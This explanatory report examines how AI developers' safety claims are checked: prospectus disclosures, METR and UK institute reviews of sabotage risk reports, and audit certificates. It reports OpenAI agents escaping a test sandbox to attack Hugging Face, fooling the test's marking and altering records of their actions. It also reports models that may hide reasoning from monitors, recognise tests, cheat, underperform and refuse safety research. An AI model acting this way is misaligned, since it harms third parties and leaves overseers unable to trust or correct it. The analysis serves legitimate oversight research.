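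Many safety claims are opinions, including Anthropic's decisions that a model is safe enough to release, which the filing describes as judgement calls. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. If Anthropic told investors that it believed a safeguard was adequate, a court could ask whether anyone had tested it without having to decide the much harder question of whether it was adequate.

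Careful wording also narrows what a court can test. Anthropic says on the cover that its Long-Term Benefit Trust "is intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". It is easy to verify that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Its independence in practice is harder to verify, and Anthropic vouches only for the intention. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the filing at length, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

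### The prospectus beside the system cards

In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that AI was not dramatically accelerating its research. In the first amendment to its filing, on 2 November, it added that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of such acceleration. Rijo identifies this wording as new since the version filed a week earlier. The two statements are compatible because the card concerned a model already tested, while in the amendment Anthropic was looking ahead and warning that the earlier finding might not last.

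The prospectus sounds far more alarming about misalignment than Anthropic's September card, which rated the current risk of catastrophic harm as "low". According to a summary on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support the earlier rating of "very low" but chose the more cautious one. Both documents could be right, because the prospectus warning is about how bad the harm from advanced AI could be, while the card's rating is about how likely catastrophic harm is from Anthropic's current models.

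In the prospectus passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that misuse "in the domain of biology" could cause even greater harm than cyberattacks. The card for Mythos 5.1 makes a more troubling claim, that a model could already help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. The card is therefore a better source on what the models can do now.

Anthropic is more consistent about models' ability to recognise tests. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft prospectus in which the company called this a significant limitation on its ability to assess safety. Anthropic had listed the same weakness in its August risk report.

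The differences make sense given each document's purpose. Anthropic gains from reassuring readers in a system card, but in a prospectus it gains from listing everything that could go wrong, because warnings reduce its legal exposure. Neither incentive reliably leads to a balanced estimate of the danger, but a serious mismatch between the two documents would give an investor's lawyer a good starting point for a case.

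### From the filing to the first trade

Anthropic amended the filing again on 10 November to set a price range of $70 to $78, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. A system card can remain unchanged after it is issued, but liability under Section 11 depends on whether a registration statement was accurate when it took effect. Anthropic and its banks therefore had to make sure that the safety text was still accurate after the new models' release.

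Anthropic priced the shares on 18 November, and they began trading the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so investors who want safer practices can complain or sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

The SEC's comment letters on the filing could show whether its staff questioned any of the safety text. The SEC normally publishes these letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so they would appear in mid-December at the earliest. Rijo reads the first amendment as an update to the accounts, not a response to the staff.

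*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. The complaint concerns the models, not whether the prospectus misled investors. A Section 11 claim would have little value while the shares trade above $83, because buyers would have no loss to recover.

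### Do the warnings commit Anthropic to anything?

A company can warn that its safeguards may fail and then do nothing to improve them. Long lists of risks are also common, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes Anthropic's admission that some capabilities may be discovered only after release. The admission doesn't oblige the company to delay a release until it knows more.

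The prospectus's warnings about AI risk have legal consequences. The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that talking about existential risk had unusually little downside for Anthropic, because it helped the company stand out from its rivals. Once directors sign a statement about that risk, they can be sued if it misleads investors. The signed statement also makes it harder for the company to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen a particular disaster. Anthropic evidently recognizes this legal risk, since it warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

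So the warnings are useful evidence of what Anthropic knew in November 2026. They do not give outsiders a right to demand better safeguards, and they may leave shareholders with fewer grounds to sue if Anthropic's safeguards fail.

### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the prospectus and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, to sound like a normal company. Some of its staff have been blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

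In Anthropic's defence, few if any companies have told investors that their technology might cause human extinction, and Anthropic acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern. There is no agreed method for estimating the odds, and investors could already read what Hubinger and Amodei had said. A company also doesn't have to report every disagreement among its staff. Hubinger's comment about the missing plan is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the state of Anthropic's own work and comes from the person in charge of it. A prospectus that described the alignment problem as largely under control would be hard to reconcile with that comment.

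Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but wants other limits to apply to the whole industry, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei made a broader promise on the day of the listing. He said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe.

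That promise was not in the registration statement, so Section 11 does not cover it. Shareholders who felt misled would have to sue under general securities fraud law and prove at least recklessness. They would struggle in any case, because Anthropic decides how much time is necessary.

### A second prospectus for the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out much of the harm it could do to everyone else. He notes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of professional skills. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

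Chakravorti draws on a register of 103 AI risks he assembled with Oxfam, so he has some stake in the idea. Several of his examples, including a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, have no obvious connection to Anthropic. They show that AI can harm people who never chose to use it, but a court or regulator could not use them to judge one company's products.

Anthropic can fairly answer the complaint that it left things out of the filing, because a prospectus exists solely to protect investors, and system cards and risk reports already address the public. The prospectus is also free for anyone to read. These points don't address the difference in liability. Shareholders misled about a safeguard may together have a claim worth billions of dollars, while a member of the public misled by a system card cannot sue under California's SB 53, because only the Attorney General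 can. Investor disclosure is especially ill-suited to covering the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Chakravorti wants to build on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. Delaware law already requires such companies to report, at least every two years, on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He says that Anthropic's reports so far describe effort more than results. But the law requires companies to send the report only to stockholders, and only those with a large enough holding can sue the directors for neglecting the public's interests. The law also allows, but does not require, a company to have an outside body certify its performance. If a Public Risk Statement followed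 the same rules, Anthropic would still decide whether to have it checked, and the people it described could not enforce it.

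## Outside reviews of developers' own reports by METR and the UK AI Security Institute

In August 2025 Anthropic gave the research organisation METR a draft of its argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work, although no law required it to seek outside review. METR has since reviewed further Anthropic reports, and it later tested Opus 5.5. OpenAI also brought in METR in July 2026, after OpenAI's own models had attacked another company. In its reviews for Anthropic, METR gave an opinion on claims the developer had written, which it did not do for Opus 5.5. These reviews are therefore much closer to attestation than ordinary outside testing is.

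### Confirming a claim or testing it another way

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what developers want from outside assessors. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper distinguishes confirmation, where outsiders examine the developer's own work, from robustness, where they test the same claim with their own methods. Outside experts can also help a developer build or run its tests, which the Forum calls supplementation.

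| Purpose | What the assessor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Reruns the developer's tests | Needs a near-identical model and full records, which are often hard to get |
| Confirmation | Judges whether the tests measure the danger | Misses mistakes made while running them |
| Confirmation | Follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion | Documents describe what the developer intended, which may differ from what it does |
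| Robustness | Applies its own tests | Methods vary in quality, and few people have the skills |
| Robustness | Attacks the safeguards | Depends on the attacker's skill and imagination |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff to the developer's team | Does not usually check the developer's claim |

An assessor confirming Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, for example, would read the test records and decide whether they support it. A separate team of biologists would design its own trials to test the judgement's robustness. The assessor can show that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but may miss what the developer missed if they work within its framework. The biologists can find dangers the developer never looked for, though their trials may measure something slightly different from the claim.

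The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and parts of its account suit them. It says that developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. It also allows a company's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the original testers, though this is still a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms.

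### What METR saw in 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code. They wrote the report as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models.

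According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed the reviewers an unredacted draft, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, but could not publish the answers.

In one of those answers, Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide its motives instead of changing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error could have been an honest one, and a follow-up question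 from an outside reviewer was enough to uncover it.

METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had spoken to only one by publication. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

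METR could be more definite about redactions because it had both versions of the text. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public report, and it judged the reasons for them reasonable. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some withheld material on the differences between models, and Anthropic added a summary.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR's main remaining objection was that monitoring a model's reasoning might reveal little, because the model could learn to act on bad motives without writing them down.

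### The 2026 reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged the report's reasoning separately from its conclusions.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
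| Models trained this way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

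METR accepted that Anthropic had found no dangerous goals, but it was not sure that Anthropic would have found them if they existed. The model might have recognised the tests as artificial, and METR already knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR would have been less confident without that record. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but a reviewer who had to give an opinion before launch would not have had it.

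METR also objected to Anthropic's evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that being singled out had put pressure on them.

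The survey would have been weak evidence even if no respondent had wavered. If 16 people chosen at random all answer no, up to about 17% of the wider group could still believe the answer is yes, at 95% confidence. A survey also measures what staff believe about the model, which may lag behind what the model can do.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but said that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and its summary of the results counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including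 METR's own tests.

A reader who learned only that METR "agreed" would miss all of this. Accountants qualify their opinions in standard wording that investors understand, but METR had to devise its own grades, and nothing prevents a developer from quoting only the favourable one.

### Who controls what the public reads

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each sabotage review before publication. The check led to no changes in 2025. In 2026, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said that this didn't affect any major conclusion.

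Anthropic also had a general right to veto the 2026 review, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR was free throughout to disclose that a review was under way. This made a veto less useful, because an announced review that never appeared would have raised suspicion. But a reviewer whose work can be vetoed may still soften its criticism, and readers would have no way to tell.

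METR resolved some of its concerns in private. For example, Anthropic's report noted that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Opus 4.6 refused less. METR wanted to know why. It dropped the point after Anthropic privately gave an explanation that satisfied it, but that explanation has not been made public.

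Anthropic privately told METR that there were methodological problems in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out harmful side tasks, and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response to METR's comments, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its updated review. Revision improves a report, but the reviewer then judges a text it helped to improve. METR handled this well in 2026 by publishing reviews of both versions and recommending that people read its review of the original. In 2025 it had published only its view of the final draft, noting how many issues it had raised before.

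METR does not mention payment in either sabotage review. It later said its standard policy is to take no money for such assessments, although it accepts free use of developers' models.

Anthropic made outside review part of its formal policy in version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company promises to publish regular risk reports and, in certain circumstances, to appoint outside experts who read the reports with few or no redactions and comment publicly. This is a firmer commitment than a pilot, but Anthropic picks the reviewers and wrote the conditions that trigger a review. It can also change those conditions, as it changed the CB-2 threshold. California could enforce the promise only if it also appears in the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53.

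### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a joint report the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices.

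| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Evidence | Its own systems and staff | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files supplied by OpenAI, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Main period | May to late July | 7 to 13 July |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Main motive for the attack | A by-product of trying to solve the test | Learning how the test was marked, so as to fool the marking |
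| OpenAI's handling of the incident | Some early signals could have prompted a faster response | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. The joint report is therefore not an attestation of OpenAI's report, even though the two came out together.

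Its findings on motive and concealment went well beyond the usual description of the incident as cheating on a test. About 700 AI agents (separately running copies of the models) had joined the attack, and some had experimented with altering the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues quoted the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts. Their private report had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

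Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. The report also omitted the specific instructions researchers had given the agents, a subject within Wijk and colleagues' scope.

OpenAI's own report contains the most damaging facts about the company. It disclosed that around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a later test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over a piece of its internal software, and it shut the software down. It restarted the cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before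 Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But outsiders examined the agents' behavior, while OpenAI provided the account of its own conduct. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model needs independent evidence of that conduct at least as much as of the agents' behavior. Even a complete account of the agents' reasoning could not show whether staff ignored an alert or whether the new safeguards would work.

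The scope was limited partly because of time. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess the planned remedies, which could take weeks or months. A narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The agreement with OpenAI left out the causes in training, the remedies, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, but its answer could shift some attention away from the company.

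OpenAI was more flexible about access. On the first visit, which lasted two days, Wijk and colleagues relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected as relevant to the intrusion. When they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a much broader set, which they verified contained the vast majority of the relevant activity. They significantly revised their report after each return visit. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, to which OpenAI had blocked access.

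OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. In an update to its notice, OpenAI (2026) said that advisers including CrowdStrike had been helping validate its understanding of the attack. This is OpenAI's description of the work, not an opinion signed by CrowdStrike.

Hugging Face had meanwhile published its own technical account in July, using evidence from the systems that the agents attacked. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's. It is also valuable because OpenAI did not choose or redact that evidence. Most safety claims have no equivalent outside evidence. If a model nearly helps someone make a weapon, for example, there is no victim with separate records.

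### A tester funded by the state

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, so it does not need fees from developers or donations from people who may have views about them. This can help it add to what developers report. In its test of GPT-6 Astra, the institute found that the model attacked outside software projects far more often than the older Sol, a comparison missing from OpenAI's summary.

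In the Forum's terms, this was a test of robustness. The institute built its own exercise rather than auditing OpenAI's, so it gave evidence against a simple reading of OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned, but no opinion on the claim as a whole. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a government tester that works to protect the public may count as a second party, closer to a large buyer than to an independent certifier.

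A state body can also use knowledge that private evaluators cannot. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside help is especially useful in classified fields, where developers may lack the data or expertise to design good tests. Government scientists who know how weapons programmes fail are better placed to judge a CB-2 claim than METR, whose main experience is with software and AI research. But the state may have to keep the best of this evidence secret, so the public would have to trust a government's summary instead of a company's.

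The institute is publicly funded, but British law does not oblige developers to submit their models, so it depends on their cooperation much as METR does. The government also has its own interests. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their products in public services, and it wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A minister who hopes for a new data centre might not welcome a harsh report on the company planning it. There is no sign that these interests affected the Astra results, which were unflattering to OpenAI. But because the institute answers to ministers, it needs protection from them as well as from developers.

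### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic still accepted such evaluators in the prospectus it filed in October.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why a permanent presence could help. The investigators first thought a recurring term in the agents' messages referred to a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An evaluator who already knew the systems would make fewer such mistakes, and would not have to wait for the developer to recognise an incident and invite them in. METR tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days, and Apollo had three days with Astra. Neither period was long enough to follow a problem that developed from May to July.

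Embedding an evaluator at a developer would not be enough by itself. Some OpenAI employees noticed trouble in May and June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. An embedded evaluator would need the right to see alerts and training records, and someone outside the company to report to. If the developer could veto publication or end the arrangement at will, the evaluator would be in much the same position as a worried employee, and perhaps a worse one, because SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors.

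Evaluators who spent months with the same colleagues would also find it harder to stay detached. They could rotate, as Gujarat's audit firms had to, but each newcomer would have to spend weeks learning the systems.

### What an evaluator stands to lose

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

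Even someone with no stake in METR's future could reasonably share their worry. If OpenAI had regretted the invitation, the next company with a serious incident might have investigated it alone, and the public would have learned less. But this means a reviewer can soften a report for honourable reasons, and refusing payment doesn't prevent that. METR also still risks losing access, which may matter more to a research organisation than a fee.

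Confidentiality terms make this pressure hard to observe. The joint report has a statement at the front that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, except where they noted it. This is useful because it lets the investigators warn readers about a redaction even when they can't describe it. The statement doesn't cover material that was irrelevant to their seven questions but important to somebody else.

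People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, who became the UK institute's chief scientist, both used to work at OpenAI. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report, came from Redwood. This experience makes many evaluators competent, and former employees can be a company's toughest critics. But an evaluator who might apply to a laboratory next year, for considerably higher pay, has some reason not to antagonize it. Banning such moves would be hard on a field this small. Requiring reviewers to disclose past employers, shareholdings and current job applications would be much less of a burden.

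The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of leading models. A developer that dislikes one evaluator cannot easily find another of the same standing, which gives METR some bargaining power. Because there are so few evaluators, METR also reviews several companies, often with the same methods, so a weakness in its approach could affect several reviews. The Forum suggests accreditation, training and sustainable funding, but does not say who should pay.

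### When an independent test is still a poor test

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest would face technical limits, and some are getting worse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for these assessments, which makes results hard to compare. Results from a single organisation can be hard to compare too. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks and five in which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did. METR had used different equipment for the two models and searched for cheating in different ways, so it could not say how much of the increase was real.

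Reviews are also limited by the amount of material. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and no team could read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues handed much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement was markedly worse than that of human researchers. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and it missed several cases where agents had altered their records. The investigators were open about the problem, and the report gives no indication that Sol hid anything deliberately, but an auditor would not normally rely on a participant in the events under review.

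Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. A model may fail a task because it can't do it, because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it performed below its ability. METR criticised Anthropic for offering little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and believed that researchers could still build tests hard enough to provide that evidence. Once a model passes all of those tests, an outside reviewer, whoever pays for the review, can no longer confirm that the model falls below a threshold.

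## SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates for AI companies

METR had to devise its own grades when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, but accountants have for decades had standard procedures for reviewing a client's written claims. AI companies already pay for such reviews, mostly to reassure business customers about their data. The best known is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), which uses criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Anthropic lists SOC 2 among its credentials, along with certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but neither shows whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

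### Two signatures in one report

A company that stores other firms' data gets similar security questions from every customer, and it can answer them with a single SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes these reports as examinations in which certified public accountants evaluate a company's controls over customer data. A control is a routine that prevents or catches a problem, such as closing employees' accounts when they leave.

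The work has five steps:

1. Management chooses the service to examine and the categories to include. Security is compulsory, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.
2. Management writes a description of the system, its main promises to customers and the controls it relies on.
3. Management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria.
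4. The accountant tests the controls by inspecting records, watching staff at work and repeating some procedures.
5. The accountant gives an opinion, which can be clean, qualified or adverse. An accountant who could not get enough evidence may decline to give one.

The finished report contains both the assertion and the opinion, so sponsor certification and third-party attestation appear in the same document. Management is responsible for the description, the assertion and the controls, and the accountant is responsible for the opinion and the tests behind it. If management refuses to sign the assertion, the accountant normally has to withdraw.

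The longest readable part of the report is often management's description of the company. A customer who skims it could easily think the accountant wrote it, when the accountant has only given an opinion on it. Management can also add a section at the end, for example to explain a failed test, and the accountant gives no opinion on that section.

Suppose a company promises to close accounts within a day of someone leaving. The accountant picks 25 departures and compares the personnel records with the access logs. If one account stayed open for nine days, the report lists the exception, and the accountant decides whether other controls made up for it. If all 25 pass, and they were drawn at random from a large number of departures, the accountant can be 95% confident only that the control failed in no more than about 11% of all departures.

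A SOC 2 examination gives reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. But the AICPA's criteria are general, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. The accountant also judges those controls partly by what the company promised its customers. Two companies with clean opinions may therefore protect their data quite differently.

SOC 2 reports come in two types.

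| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | One date | A period, often six to twelve months |
| Opinion on the controls | They are suitably designed | They are suitably designed and worked throughout the period |
| Test results in the report | None on whether the controls kept working | Each test of a control and its result |

A company could earn a clean Type 1 report for a procedure that its staff started following the same day. A Type 2 report is much stronger evidence. Anthropic lists both and offers copies of its compliance documents on request through an online portal. Accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to customers and others who know enough to interpret them, so the public usually learns only that a report exists.

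### A certificate for the way a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation develops or uses AI. To earn a certificate, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It must also give reasons for leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard.

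ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a model's capabilities. The company chooses how much risk it will accept, and the auditor checks whether it has a sound process for making and reviewing that choice. A developer could find that its model was dangerous, record the finding, have its leadership accept the risk, release the model and keep its certificate.

That is a real limitation, but good management still matters for safety. A company that doesn't know who can stop a dangerous test has a safety problem even if its biologists are excellent. Unlike most system cards, the certificate also expires after three years, with an audit at least once a year in between, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it.

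### Who checks the certifier

ISO's system has a second layer of checks called accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines whether a certifier is competent and impartial. The body reads the certifier's files and sends people to watch its auditors at work. In the United States, the main accreditation body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which foreign accreditation bodies assess in turn. *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (AARC-360, 2026) describes the audit firm's own accreditation as authority to certify organisations' AI management systems. Certifiers can also sell ISO certificates without accreditation, so careful buyers check for it.

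SOC 2 relies on licensing instead. American states license accountants and can revoke their licences, and accounting firms undergo periodic peer review by other accountants. A firm that signs a careless SOC 2 report therefore risks its licence as well as its fee.

In both accreditation and peer review, the reviewer normally reads the audit file and may watch part of the work, but doesn't repeat the audit. Gujarat's back-checkers, by contrast, went to the factory and measured the pollution again. A reviewer who reads only the file may well miss invented evidence that looks consistent.

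### AIUC-1 and the accountants

Unlike SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 covers the behaviour of a particular AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society.

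For an AIUC-1 certificate, an outside auditor collects evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of prompts written to make it misbehave. Auditors examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an audit firm that gained full accreditation in November. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

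| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker examines | Controls over a service and its data | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Who issues the result | An accounting firm | A certification body | AIUC |
| Who oversees the checker | State boards and peer reviewers | An accreditation body | AIUC |
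| Usual frequency | Yearly | Yearly audits, renewal every three years | Quarterly tests, yearly audit |

The main objection to AIUC-1, shown in the last column, is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agent, issues the certificate, approves the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. To be accredited, Sensiba had to audit Cresta, a customer-service platform, while AIUC watched. That is a sensible way to judge an auditor, but ANAB, unlike AIUC, does not sell insurance to the companies its certifiers approve. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the rating agencies that banks paid before 2008, and notes that the vendor also chooses the auditor and which agent to certify.

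AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. The argument has some force, since most certifiers pay nothing when a product they approved goes wrong. If AIUC insures an agent for up to $5 million and finds a flaw with a 2% chance of causing a claim for the full amount, its expected loss is $100,000, which may well exceed what it earns from that customer. But if the same flaw could cause $5 billion in damage to the public, AIUC's expected loss would still be $100,000, because the policy is capped at $5 million. The incentive would also weaken if AIUC passed most of the risk to other insurers, or if the agent's owner bought only the certificate.

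In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports their claim that it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article by Avani Desai. She runs Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor, so she has an interest in the certification's success. Journal of Accountancy describes the certification as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

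The pairing makes sense because a SOC 2 report can show that a company controls who changes an agent's software, and AIUC's tests can show how the agent responds to an attack. It also brings in accountants who must follow their profession's independence rules. But AIUC's role is less independent than the accountants', unless the final version separates its testing from its sale of insurance. The AICPA also has an interest in the pairing, because its members will be able to sell the new service.

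The early certificates are narrow. CFO Dive reported that KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had obtained one for aIQ Capture, an internal agent that interviews staff to record their expertise. That certificate gives no information about KPMG's other AI tools. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

### What a Texas certificate for Claude covers

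Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification is public, but its scope is harder to find. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard, a general description of it and a date in October 2025. It doesn't list the products or offices the certificate covers. In its announcement, Anthropic linked the certification to safety as AI systems become more powerful, and directed readers to its Trust Center for the certificate.

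A certificate from Texas is more specific. The state requires the cloud services its agencies buy to pass a security programme called TX-RAMP. On 9 April 2026, it granted Claude a certificate at Level 2, the higher of the programme's two main levels. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, this is closer to second-party checking, because the state is protecting itself as a buyer.

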